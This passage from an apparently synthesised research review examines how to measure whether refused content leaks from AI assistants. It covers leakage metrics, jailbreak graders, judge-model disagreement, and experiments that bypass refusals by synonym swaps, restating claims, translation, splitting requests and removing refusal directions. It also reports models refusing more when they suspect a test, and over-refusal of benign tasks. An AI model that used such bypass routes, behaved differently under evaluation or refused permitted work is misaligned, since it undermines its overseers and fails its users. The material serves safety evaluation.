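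The proof is valid but relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the model can carry out any encoding the user describes, that a text must be forbidden if a user might know the code, and that the checker sees only the reply. The user normally has to explain the code to the model, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their impossibility result does not cover checks that read both sides of the conversation. Such checks still have to interpret the user's instructions, which can contain programs.

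The third argument applies to limits on both wording and meaning. Any complex text can be built from simpler parts, and a model must be allowed to produce the simplest of them to be useful. A user who collects permitted parts in separate conversations and combines them gets the forbidden text, even though every reply passed the check. Even a checker that permits only two different replies lets through one bit per reply, which is enough to deliver the answer key in 40 messages.

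This argument also has a limit, because the user must know how the parts fit together. A model that supplies letters of the alphabet reveals nothing, since anyone who can put them in the right order already has the text. The answer key is an unusually easy case because the question numbers show where each answer goes. When the hard part is arranging the pieces, getting permitted pieces from the model may not help the user much.

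*Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the paper, concedes that attackers may not reliably find the cases no checker can verify, so demanding complete verification may be "overly conservative". But it maintains that people could reliably exploit encoding and combination. The guarantee it can offer requires restricting the model to replies that somebody has approved in advance, which would turn the model into a large lookup table. Even then, the provider would have to check every combination of approved replies.

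### Measuring what leaks

The next step was to give up judging replies as acceptable or unacceptable and to measure how much they help. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, compare the user's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after he talks to the assistant. If *p* is the probability he gave the correct answer before and *p′* the probability afterwards, the "impermissible information leakage" is

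*p′* × log(*p′* / *p*)

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. The logarithm measures how far his confidence has moved, and multiplying by *p′* gives less weight to a change that leaves him unsure. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% and a rise from 10% to 90% are both ninefold, but the first gives about 0.03 bits and the second about 2.85.

This formula accounts for the baseline, which is the student's chance of answering correctly before getting help. A student guessing among four options gains 2 bits from learning the answer. If an explanation of the method instead raises his chance from 25% to 80%, he gains 1.34 bits. If the same explanation raises a stronger student's chance from 90% to 95%, she gains 0.07 bits.

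Mutual information, the standard quantity in information theory, includes every change in what the user believes, while the leakage measure includes only movement towards restricted answers. Suppose the assistant convinces the guessing student that the answer is B when it is really C. His beliefs have moved by 2 bits, counted over all the options, but the leakage is zero because he is no closer to the answer the school is protecting. That is the right result for secrecy, but it also means an assistant could score perfectly by lying, so a provider could not use the measure as its only standard.

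The measure detects help that checking each reply separately would miss. Glukhov and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where one language model tried to get information from another that was protected by filters. With one attacking model, sets of innocuous questions produced an average leakage of 0.95, compared with 0.43 for an established method of provoking forbidden replies. The filters also flagged the innocuous questions less often. On chemistry questions, the difference in leakage for the same attacking model was smaller and could have been due to chance.

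#### A guarantee and what it costs

Glukhov and colleagues then define a safeguard called a (*k*, *ε*) information censorship mechanism, which keeps the expected leakage over *k* exchanges at or below *ε*. This limit must hold for the most revealing messages a user could send and for every starting belief in a set that the provider specifies. Setting *k* requires the provider to choose a unit, and specifying the set of beliefs requires it to choose a baseline.

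They build one such mechanism from a technique survey researchers use to protect respondents. The assistant gives its real reply with probability *t* and otherwise returns something harmless, such as a blank. To find *t*, the provider divides the leakage it will tolerate per exchange by the most that any exchange could leak. If the school tolerates half a bit per message and a message could leak at most 2 bits, *t* is one quarter. The expected leakage over 20 messages is then at most 10 bits.

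Wherever the mechanism operates, honest users get on average a quarter of the usefulness they would otherwise have had, and few people would keep using an assistant that ignored three messages in four. A student can also defeat the protection by repeating each question until he gets a real reply. This takes an average of four attempts per question, or 80 messages for the whole key, so the school would have to cap the number of messages as well.

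A different mechanism might be less crude, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that any mechanism with such a guarantee restricts some honest users. People whose legitimate interests overlap with the forbidden question lose the most. For example, a student revising quadratic equations for next month's exam gets less help if next week's test contains one.

The guarantee also rests on assumptions that a provider would struggle to meet. It needs a list of forbidden questions, a safe reply that reveals nothing, and a figure for the worst possible message. If the replies depend on each other in ways that reveal more, leakage over *k* exchanges can exceed *k* times the leakage of one, and the bound needs an additional term, which may be large.

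The result also depends on how the school defines a forbidden question. If it treats each test question as forbidden, every answer scores 2 bits. If it treats the whole key as a single forbidden answer, a student with ten of the twenty answers scores only 0.00002 bits, because he still has almost no chance of stating the complete key. He scores 9.5 bits with 19 answers and 40 with all 20. An alarm based on the whole-key score would not go off until he had nearly all the answers.

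Glukhov and colleagues compare this problem with the history of data privacy. Removing names from datasets failed to protect privacy because people could be identified by combining the remaining details with other sources. Researchers then developed differential privacy, which limits how much a released result can depend on any one person. Privacy researchers had a clear unit to protect, the individual's record, but restricted knowledge has no equivalent unit.

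### How many queries an attacker needs

A leakage rate can also be converted into a minimum number of queries. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) consider an attacker who wants to learn some target property and can tolerate a probability *ε* of being wrong. (Here *ε* is an error rate, whereas above it was an amount of leakage.) They state that if each query leaks at most *I* bits about the target, the attacker needs at least log₂(1/*ε*) / *I* queries. Doubling the leakage per query therefore halves the minimum.

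Tests of this relationship covered seven models and three kinds of attack: extracting a hidden system prompt, provoking a harmful reply and recovering text that a model had been trained to forget. When attackers adapted to earlier replies, the number of queries they needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the leakage. They needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer, about a hundred when they also saw the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and a few dozen when they saw its full reasoning. A provider can therefore slow some attacks considerably by withholding the probabilities and the reasoning.

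Kaneko and Baldwin state the short formula for targets of any size, but it fails for small ones. A student who receives one answer in one message knows it for certain, yet with a 1% error rate and 2 bits per message, the formula gives a minimum of four messages. Their version for a target with *K* possible values is safer: at least ((1 − *ε*) log₂ *K* − 1) / *I* queries. For the whole key, with 40 bits to find, 2 bits per message and a 10% error rate, it gives a minimum of 18 messages. The true minimum is 20, because a student who guesses even the last answer will be wrong three times in four.

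These bits measure progress towards whatever target the researcher chose, which doesn't have to be harmful. A 40-bit answer key and a 40-bit list of coin tosses give the same results. In the tests on harmful replies, the target was whether a classifier would flag the reply, so the count measures how quickly an attacker finds a request that succeeds, but not how much the reply would help them.

### Why real content resists counting

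The information in the answer key can be measured because there is a fixed list of questions, each with four possible answers, and the student starts by guessing. Most restricted content has none of these features. Nobody can list every possible way to explain a technique, so there is no way to say what probability a user gave to the right one. Glukhov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in their experiments because the fixed options let them measure the attacking model's confidence before and after the attack.

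Pieces of real knowledge also overlap. A second explanation of the same method doubles the text but may teach the student hardly anything more. Other pieces are of little use until they are combined. A beginner can't bake a cake with only the list of ingredients or only the oven temperatures, but can manage with both.

Bits measure how much uncertainty a reply removes, which can be very different from how useful it is. A long encyclopaedia article may contain much that the reader did not know but nothing he can use. If he has spent a week on a method and wants to know whether it works, the most valuable reply is a single "yes", which carries at most one bit if he thought success and failure equally likely.

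## How experiments measure whether refused content gets through

Restricted content can rarely be counted in bits, so most experiments count responses. A researcher sends an assistant many requests, labels each response and compares how often each label occurs. This is tricky because an assistant can stop refusing without giving the user anything they wanted.

### The paired design

To test an indirect route, a researcher requests the same content directly and by that route, keeping the model version, settings and instructions the same. In the school example, the researcher asks for the answer key in one request, and in the other supplies a foreign-language copy and asks for a translation. If the assistant refuses to give the key but translates the copy, the content has leaked through the indirect route.

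Each request also needs a harmless control of the same form. The controls could use the answer key to an old test the school has already published. One would ask for the key and another would ask for a translation of it. If the assistant garbles the old key as well, it probably failed on the current one because it can't translate the language well enough, rather than because of the policy. If it refuses to translate the old key, it is reacting to the form of the request.

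The design produces three rates. The refusal rate is the share of requests the assistant declines, the delivery rate is the share for which it supplies the restricted content in usable form, and the over-refusal rate is measured on the controls. The refusal and delivery rates need not add up to 100%, since many responses neither refuse nor deliver the content.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, used a paired design to test eight open models. In each request, they replaced a word that strongly affected refusal with a synonym, then compared the result with replacing a word that hardly affected it. On harmful requests, replacing the word with the strong effect lowered refusals by 8 to 23 percentage points, but the measured harmfulness of the responses rose by at most 0.04.

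### An invented example

Suppose a researcher sends 100 direct requests for restricted content and 100 matching requests by an indirect route.

| Response | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 95 | 40 |
| Useless answer | 3 | 35 |
| Common knowledge | 0 | 15 |
| Restricted content in usable form | 2 | 10 |

The refusal rate falls by 55 points, while the delivery rate rises by only 8. Counting every missing refusal as a leak would therefore overstate the increase in leaks almost sevenfold. The indirect route still delivers the refused content five times as often as the direct one.

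The delivery gap is also less certain than the refusal gap. If the two columns were independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the delivery gap would run from about 1.5 to 14.5 points. Matching each indirect request to its direct version can narrow that range and show which deliveries are leaks. A delivery is a leak only if the assistant refused the matching direct request. The assistant failed to refuse five direct requests, so between five and ten of the indirect deliveries are leaks, depending on which requests they match.

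The indirect route delivers restricted content in more answers than the direct route, 10 compared with two. Counting only the responses that were not refusals would misleadingly make the indirect route look safer, because those 10 are out of 60 answers (17%), while the two direct ones are out of five (40%).

The controls help to explain the 35 useless answers. If the assistant handles harmless requests well by the same route, it may be holding back on the restricted ones, or their subject may be harder. If it fails just as often on the controls, its lack of skill is the user's main protection. A better model could then deliver the restricted content in many of those cases, even if it were just as willing to refuse.

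### Scoring usefulness as well as non-refusal

Researchers often study indirect routes as jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards. Many early studies counted a jailbreak as successful whenever the model did not explicitly refuse. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate from translating requests into a language with few speakers. The answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

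The StrongREJECT grader gives a refusal a score of zero. It rates any other answer for how specific and how convincing it is, converts both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, and averages them.

Souly and colleagues compared several graders with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On the same scale, a search for refusal phrases overestimated jailbreak success by 0.48 on average, while the StrongREJECT grader overestimated it by 0.01. The phrase search also tended to misrank the jailbreak methods by effectiveness.

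An answer can be specific and convincing but wrong. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made models refuse maths and biology questions with known answers, so that they would not have to judge dangerous answers. They then bypassed the refusals and checked how many answers were correct. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses, counting only the questions it answers. A model that normally gets 90% right but gets 45% right after the bypass has a jailbreak tax of 50%.

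One method of bypassing refusals reduced accuracy on maths questions by 92%, while other methods barely reduced it. Methods that prevented refusals equally well could differ greatly in how useful the answers were.

In one test, researchers reworded school maths problems to mention dangerous objects, so that a model's existing safety training would react. As a control, they also reworded the problems to mention harmless things like unicorns, and kept only those the model solved in that version. This made it unlikely that the rewording itself, rather than the bypass of the safety training, had caused the errors.

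The tax is an unreliable safeguard. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an average loss of 33.1% in the weakest Claude model they tested and 7.7% in the strongest. Developers have since released more capable models. Tests on a weak model may therefore greatly underestimate what a stronger one would provide by the same route.

#### Graders that check the answer

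Newer graders try to determine whether an answer would work. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, require an answer to be relevant, correct, in a workable order and reasonably complete. Their grader, SEAV, splits the answer into steps, checks each one against web sources, identifies which steps depend on others and gives an overall score. It would mark down software instructions that run a program before installing it, even if every step was accurate.

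Wu and colleagues tested SEAV on 154 answers in which models gave deliberately wrong information instead of refusing. StrongREJECT classified 95.5% of these answers as successful jailbreaks, compared with 42.2% for SEAV. That is a large improvement, but SEAV still misjudged 42.2% of the answers if they were all as wrong as intended, which Wu and colleagues did not check for each one.

On three of four public benchmarks, SEAV rejected between 22% and 51% of sampled answers that earlier graders had counted as successes. Wu and colleagues offer SEAV as a supplement to other measures, because an assistant that tries to help with a forbidden request has broken its policy even if it gets the facts wrong. A study of leaks should report both inaccurate attempts to help and accurate forbidden answers, since a provider would fix them differently.

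*JailMeter* (2026) counts a jailbreak as successful only if the response addresses the harmful intent and completely answers the original question. Its judgments matched human labels 97.27% of the time on its own test set. The completeness requirement works for single answers but not for requests split into parts, because each reply would be incomplete even if a student could combine them into the whole answer key. For split requests, the grader has to read the replies together, or the researcher has to measure how much each one adds, as Glukhov and colleagues do.

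### When judge models disagree

Most studies use a judge model, a language model that labels each response, because human labeling is too slow and expensive. The choice of judge can affect the results more than the choice of route. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight models label the same 900 responses as refusals, evasions, compliant answers or gibberish. Depending on the judge, 38.4% to 61.4% of the responses counted as something other than a refusal, and 1.0% to 24.8% counted as compliant.

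Three small judges caused most of the second range by labelling compliant answers as evasive, apparently because they relied on an answer's style. Without them, the highest compliance rate was about twice the lowest. Overall agreement rates can hide this error. On a second set of 900 responses, one small judge found no compliant answers but still agreed with a stronger reference model on 78% of labels. The reference model had labelled 71.6% of that set as refusals, so labelling every response a refusal would have produced nearly the same agreement rate.

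The reference may itself have undercounted compliance. On samples from the two sets, human annotators judged that 27.1% and 28.2% of responses complied, compared with 16.5% and 14.9% according to the reference. The human samples were small, so these figures are rough.

The labelling instructions also affect the measured rates. When a user asks how to do something harmful, a model may explain how to prevent it instead. Counting such replies as evasions rather than refusals raised one judge's non-refusal rate by 8.9 points. This change and two others made after the first round of labelling raised the rate by 16.3 points in total but barely changed the compliance rate. Bin Safi therefore recommends publishing both rates, the number of responses given each label and the exact instructions to the judge. A reader could then see that a judge had labelled 330 answers evasive and only nine compliant,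 and ask to see some of the evasive ones.

The judges in *ShallowDefend* (2026) also agreed only moderately about individual responses. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges are better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that an attack may score higher because the judge wrongly rates its responses as harmful, without obtaining anything more harmful.

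Using the same judge for both routes in a paired experiment cancels out the judge's errors only if they are equally frequent on each route. They may not be when one route involves translation. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compared two judges on an older, small model's responses in ten languages. Neither judge labelled any English responses invalid, but of a little over 300 Swahili responses, one labelled 94 invalid and the other 71. Their counts of unsafe Swahili responses were close, at 129 and 133. Counting every response not labelled safe as a leak would have included the invalid ones and made the gap between languages look much larger.

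Zhang and colleagues describe another problem with their own labels, which count a response as a refusal if it contains a refusal sentence, even when the model goes on to answer. An AI tutor that says it can't share the answer key and then lists the answers would be labeled as refusing. Graders should therefore label separately whether a response contains a refusal and whether it provides the refused content.

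### Public content, weak routes and suspicious models

Whether the 15 common-knowledge answers in the invented example give users any uplift depends on what those users could achieve without the assistant. StrongREJECT can't measure this, because Souly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that anyone with internet access could give a good answer to within an hour. That made the answers easy to check and the questions safe to publish. But even a perfect score shows only that a model would answer and was able to. To measure uplift, a study would also have to test similar people without the assistant.

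An average across routes can also hide one that fails often. Suppose five routes each deliver restricted content 1% of the time and a sixth delivers it 25% of the time. The average is 5%, but a user who knows about the sixth route has no reason to use the others. Researchers should report each route separately. They should also retest the worst one on new requests, because the highest of six rates measured on small samples is often partly due to chance.

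Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran one open model 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they often made the model suspicious. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its written reasoning did not mention a test, and 79.8% when it suspected a safety test. Some requests may provoke both suspicion and refusal, so the difference does not prove that suspicion causes refusals. If suspicion does cause them, paired experiments could exaggerate the gap in refusals between direct and indirect requests, since a blunt request for forbidden content looks more like a safety test than a translation job does.

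### What developers report in system cards

Developers publish their own test results in the system cards that accompany new models. The main measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions comply with OpenAI's safety policies. In the invented example, the rate would be 98% for direct requests and 90% by the indirect route, if the policy allowed the common-knowledge answers. The rate is closer to a measure of delivery than of refusal. However, a careful refusal and a failed attempt to help can both count as safe, so the rate doesn't show how much of the safety would remain if the model became more capable.

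OpenAI reports over-refusal separately and also tests longer conversations. In some, the harmful purpose is clear only from the conversation as a whole. In others, an automated attacker adapts to the model's replies, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help across a set number of attempts. A model that fails one attempt in ten would pass a test of ten independent attempts only 35% of the time.

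The tests with tools examine the model's actions as well as its final reply, which matters when a tool such as the school's marking program can print the key.

Anthropic also reports results for single requests, longer conversations and over-refusal separately, and these can differ. Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor in longer conversations. Anthropic also looked at when Claude Sonnet 5 raises concerns, and found that it tended to do so earlier than previous models. Timing matters when users ask for content one part at a time, because if the assistant first refuses a student at question 15, the student already has fourteen answers.

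These comparisons isolate the effect of a route only if the developer tests the same content through each route. A model may score lower with tools than in conversation because the tool tests contain harder requests. OpenAI also deliberately chose difficult examples and warns that its error rates do not represent ordinary use.

The results also depend on how much of the product the developer tests. OpenAI runs its main safety tests without the surrounding safeguards, so the results do not show how often an output classifier would catch a leak. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. In an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it tests safety at the lowest reasoning settings, which most people use, and capabilities at the highest. At a higher setting, a model might recognise disguised requests more often, or it might correctly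 complete a difficult translation it would otherwise get wrong. Only testing at both settings would show which effect is larger.

### Testing a model against its written policy

OpenAI has also tested its models directly against the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses, each with a note on what compliance requires. In one, a developer tells the assistant to answer only with a single haiku, a user asks for three, and the compliant response is one haiku.

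A grading model receives the Model Spec, the conversation and the note. It scores the response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. To check the notes, OpenAI had people label sample responses and investigated every case where the grader disagreed with their labels. GPT-4o complied in 72% of conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. OpenAI attributes a small part of the improvement to judging older models by rules written after their training.

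These scores measure conformity, which is broader than preventing leaks. A model can also lose points for over-refusal or poor style, so its overall score could rise even if it leaked more, provided it improved enough in other areas.

The test also averages fewer than three conversations per clause, which is too few to estimate how often a model misapplies a rule as intricate as the transformation exception. Guo and Wolfe call it a "low-resolution view" and advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test does not weight conversations by importance or by how often such situations arise. The first version covers simple, everyday text conversations. OpenAI plans to add more tool use, longer conversations and adversarial prompts, which would bring the test closer to the indirect routes. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* says that evaluations can miss patterns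 of real use such as extremely long chats, and that some violations are hard for users to notice.

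## Experiments that change the wording, the language or the task

In 2023, several research groups found that a model's refusals often failed when the same request arrived in a different form. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt traced this to training. A model learns its general abilities from a large and varied body of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples, so it can do many things that its safety training never covered. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reports that unsafe requests got past GPT-4's safeguards less than 1% of the time in English but nearly half the time in low-resource languages, for which little digital text exists. A December 2023 paper by Fu and colleagues, listed in the survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), calls summarisation "weakly aligned" in its title.

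Wei and colleagues called for safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the models they protect, and argued that making models larger would not be enough. According to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, with minimal differences between seven languages. It refused only 0.06% of harmless requests, so it did not reach the first figure by refusing everything that looked suspicious. But the seven languages, which include Arabic, Hindi and Russian, all have many speakers and plenty of text online, so the result does not cover the languages in which GPT-4 did worst.

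Experiments have also improved since Souly and colleagues found that translated requests mostly drew useless answers. Several newer studies compare matched versions of a request and record both whether the model refused and what it supplied. Some also alter the model's internal workings to learn why it treats the versions differently.

### Changing the wording

Zhang and colleagues found that replacing one influential word with a synonym lowered refusals of harmful requests in all eight models they tested, while adding little harmful content. Five of the models are from the Qwen3.5 family and differ mainly in size, measured by the number of parameters (numbers adjusted during training). The changes below are in percentage points.

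| Qwen3.5 model | Change in refusals | Change in harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters | −15.7 | −1.4 |
| 2 billion | −19.5 | +2.6 |
| 4 billion | −11.4 | +1.0 |
| 9 billion | −9.1 | +0.2 |
| 27 billion | −7.6 | +0.4 |

Among models with at least 2 billion parameters, larger ones were less sensitive to the change. The smallest model is an exception, perhaps because its safeguards were already weak, with about 24% of its responses harmful under the original wording. For the smallest model and the two largest, the changes in harmful responses are small enough to be due to chance.

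Five models from one family are weak evidence for a trend, and none is nearly as large as the leading commercial models. The 27-billion-parameter model still refused less often after the change, which fits Wei and colleagues' warning that size alone would not solve the problem.

In the three largest Qwen models, wording had a much larger effect on harmless requests than on harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues also tested harmless requests that sound suspicious, and the largest model refused about 90% of them. Replacing one word lowered that rate by 29 points, nearly four times the effect on harmful requests. For that model, sensitivity to wording mostly causes over-refusal. Llama 3.2 3B showed the opposite pattern. Its refusal rate fell by 23 points on harmful requests but by only 5 on harmless ones, of which it had originally refused just 13%.

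An irrelevant word could also make models refuse more often. Zhang and colleagues took requests that all eight models had been answering, from a set labelled harmful, and added an unrelated harmful-sounding word to the end of each. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 points. The requests had not become any more harmful, so the rise does not show an improvement in safety. One model refused more often even though it could identify the unrelated word in a separate conversation.

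The synonyms may sometimes have changed the meaning of the request. Zhang and colleagues asked two other language models whether each edited request was still for the same thing. For the harmful requests, one answered yes for 58% of the edits and the other for 71%. On the edits that both accepted, refusals fell by only 1 to 10 points, compared with 8 to 23 points for all edits. Some of the larger drop therefore probably came from edits that made harmful requests milder, and answering a milder request is not a leak. No human checked the edits, so the smaller range is also uncertain.

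#### Equivalent statements

Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, changed the form of requests while keeping the complete message the same. They asked image generators to draw a sign bearing a harmful statement, such as a stereotype, either directly or in a restated form that endorsed the same claim. They chose 300 requests that had produced no image from OpenAI's gpt-image-2 when first made directly, then tried both versions of each. The generator returned an image for 16.3% of the direct versions and 43.3% of the restated ones. Of the 130 images from restated requests, 124 endorsed the original claim.

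Unlike in the synonym experiment, the model produced the requested content in most of the cases where it no longer refused, probably because the task required little of it. A model needs the relevant knowledge to give instructions, but someone who asks for a sign has already supplied the text, so the generator only has to draw it.

The 300 cases exaggerate how often this happens, because Xu and colleagues selected cases that had failed at first. In a random sample of 100 from the same collection, gpt-image-2 returned images for 78% of the direct versions and 91% of the restated ones. Three other generators accepted at least 95% of the direct versions, so restating them made almost no difference. On a separate set of hateful statements, one of these three accepted 53% of the direct versions and 81% of the restated ones.

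Xu and colleagues could not inspect the safeguards on commercial image generators, so they looked for the cause in an open language model, Qwen3.5-VL-27B. Across 108 matched sets of text requests, it refused 29.6% of the direct statements and 19.4% of the restated ones. They then studied 13 sets in which it had refused only the direct statement. In all 13, its answer to the restatement endorsed the original claim, so it had not simply misunderstood.

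As a language model reads a message, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its internal state at that layer. Xu and colleagues gave the model the restated message but, at one layer, replaced its internal state with the one the direct statement had produced. The model then refused in 12 of the 13 cases. This shows that a difference in internal state caused the difference in refusals, even though the model had identified both messages as making the same claim.

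The substitution would not work as a safeguard, because a provider would need the direct version of every restated message. Xu and colleagues therefore averaged the differences from the 13 cases into a single fixed correction. On 15 new cases, the correction restored refusal in 11, while random changes of the same size restored it in at most two. The correction also made the model refuse two of 26 harmless requests it had previously answered. The samples are small, and the image generators may have failed for a different reason. Still, the experiment suggests that some leaks happen because the model recognises a harmful message but doesn't refuse it, rather than because it is too well disguised.

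### Changing the language

Most translation experiments put the whole request into another language. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, instead tested whether it matters which part is translated. They divided each harmful request into an instruction (what the assistant should produce) and a subject (what the output should be about). In the harmless request "Write a summary of the marking notes", the instruction is "Write a summary" and the subject is "the marking notes". They wrote each part in English, Chinese or Spanish and left the connecting words in English, which gave nine versions of every request.

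The study's main figure is a difference of about 5.3 percentage points between the refusal rates for two partly translated versions of the same requests. Only the instruction is translated in one version, and only the subject is translated in the other. The figure does not compare English requests with translated ones or measure how often harmful content got through.

Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a 5.3-point gap in both languages. DeepSeek showed one in only one language, and its gap in the other was half a point in the opposite direction. Each 5.3-point gap comes from a net difference of only ten requests out of about 190. In one comparison, 12 requests drew a refusal only in one version and two only in the other. Testing several comparisons makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. After Zhou and colleagues corrected for this, none of the four gaps was statistically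 significant with their main judge model. Two were significant with their second judge.

They later tested two more models. Mistral Small 4 had a gap of 13.7 points in one language and 2.6 points in the other, and the larger gap remained significant after a stricter correction. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of the requests in every version, with gaps below two points. Across the four models, the choice of which part to put in another language clearly matters for one and may matter for two. It can make little difference for GPT-5.4-mini, which refuses nearly everything.

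In the three 5.3-point comparisons, the version that drew fewer refusals also drew useful harmful content 3.7 to 5.9 points more often. Zhang and colleagues, however, found almost no such increase in the larger Qwen models. When refusals fall by five or ten points, nearly all of the additional answers may be harmful, or hardly any, depending on the model and the route.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gaps. Zhou and colleagues separately asked Gemini to state what each mixed-language request meant, and it recovered both parts 70.4% of the time. Among requests it understood in both versions, the gaps were 4.6 and 6.0 points. A human check of 185 responses also supports the refusal labels. The two judge models matched the final human label on refusals for 182 and 183 responses, and on harmful content for 178 and 177.

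The amount of translated text is harder to rule out as an explanation. In Chinese, the subject averaged 14.3 characters and the instruction 6.1, so the version with the translated subject contained more than twice as much Chinese. The results also cover a narrower range of requests than Zhou and colleagues first sampled. They kept only requests whose translations preserved the original intent, which removed every copyright request and most of the chemical and biological ones.

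#### Languages with little digital text

Chinese and Spanish are among the languages models handle best. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested an older open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, in English and four languages with far less digital text. A moderation model classified Qwen's responses as complying with 4.9% of harmful requests in English and with 24.7%, 61.5%, 87.9% and 92.0% in the other four languages.

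These rates count every response that was not a refusal, including useless answers. In the language with 24.7% compliance, 16% of attacks succeeded by a separate measure. The model probably also writes poorly in the languages with the highest compliance, which would limit how much usable content it supplied. But a more fluent model that refused as rarely would not have this limit.

Ivanova mainly asked whether refusal works the same way inside the model in every language. Arditi and colleagues had found in 2024 that a model's tendency to refuse depends largely on one pattern in its internal state, called the refusal direction. To find it, researchers average the internal states produced by harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. Adding this pattern makes the model refuse more, and removing it makes the model refuse less. Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that a refusal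 direction found in one language works almost equally well in others, but only one of their 14 languages was clearly low-resource.

Adding the English refusal direction lowered the model's compliance with harmful requests from about 24% to 1% in the language whose original refusal rate was closest to that of English. In the two languages with the highest compliance, the model still complied with 41% and 43% of harmful requests, down from 88% and 92%.

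The model may comply more in some languages because its internal states separate harmful and harmless requests less clearly in them. In English, the two kinds of request formed fairly separate groups, scoring 0.356 on a scale where 0 means that the groups overlap and 1 means that they are completely distinct. The two languages with the highest compliance scored only 0.046 and 0.065. Ivanova also derived refusal directions from those two languages, but they did not reliably control refusals in any language, including their own.

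This looks like a different problem from the one Xu and colleagues found. Their model detected that the restated message endorsed a harmful claim but did not refuse it, while Ivanova's model may not have detected that many of the requests were harmful. Strengthening the refusal signal is a poor remedy for Ivanova's model, because a model that can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones is likely to refuse both. The method carries some risk of this even in English. When Zhang and colleagues strengthened a similar signal in one Qwen model, refusals of harmless requests rose by 5.8 points. Better training data in the neglected languages would address the cause more directly.

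Ivanova tested only one model, with machine translations that she checked using her knowledge of related languages. Her results do not conflict with Anthropic's, which cover none of her four low-resource languages. Together, the results suggest that a provider could report consistent refusals across languages while speakers of less common languages receive weaker protection.

### Changing the task

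Other experiments keep the kind of text the same and change the assistant's task. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, harmless, sensitive and harmful texts to process. They began with five tasks, including translation, sentiment analysis, rephrasing and answering questions from a supplied text, and later added more to reach twelve. Their work builds on *SafeConstellations* (Maskey, Yadav and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a way to reduce over-refusal by adjusting the model's internal state differently for each task.

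The 2026 study counts a refusal as an error when the task is benign, "irrespective of the sensitivity or harmfulness of the underlying content". By that definition, an assistant should always translate a text or judge its sentiment. The study gives no over-refusal rate for rephrasing, because an instruction to rewrite something can itself be harmful. Five of the other tasks show how much the rate varied.

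| Task | Requests | Refusals counted as errors | What a complete answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 49 | 36.7% | The whole text in another language |
| Sentiment analysis | 47 | 27.7% | One label, such as "negative" |
| Finding keywords | 645 | 24.0% | A few words from the text |
| Labelling parts of speech | 186 | 1.6% | Every word of the text, with a label |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 30 | 0% | The part that answers the question |

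The model's refusals did not depend on how much of the text it would have to repeat. It often refused to give a one-word judgment of a text's sentiment but almost never refused to label parts of speech, which repeats every word. A policy based on what reaches the user would produce the opposite pattern. The comparison is rough because the tasks had different numbers of requests and possibly different mixes of text. The translation rate is based on only 49 requests and could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 51%.

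Maskey and colleagues found a possible explanation in the model's internal states, which grouped requests mainly by task. Texts that the model wrongly refused to translate were close to texts it translated, and far from the harmful requests it correctly refused. A single direction in those states accounted for most of the correct refusals but less than half of the mistaken ones. The same contrast appeared in two other small models, though much more weakly.

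Over-refusal is hard to remove without making the model answer more harmful requests. In one test, the model wrongly refused 55% of benign tasks and correctly refused 65% of harmful requests. Removing the general refusal direction reduced these rates to 25% and 20%. The task-specific method from the 2025 study eliminated the mistaken refusals but reduced correct refusals to 30%. It did better on both measures than removing the general direction, but the model still answered most harmful requests.

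#### Classifying text that someone finds offensive

A developer can considerably reduce refusals on sensitive text, at least for simple tasks. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, asked 16 open models to classify texts while playing people from various backgrounds. On average, the models refused 1.37% of the time when judging whether one sentence followed from another, 5.64% when rating politeness and 14.68% when rating offensiveness.

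These refusals are errors under almost any policy. The answer is a label or a number, so it can't pass on restricted content from the text, whoever wrote it. Refusals also block a common legitimate use, since content moderators need tools that can recognise offensive messages.

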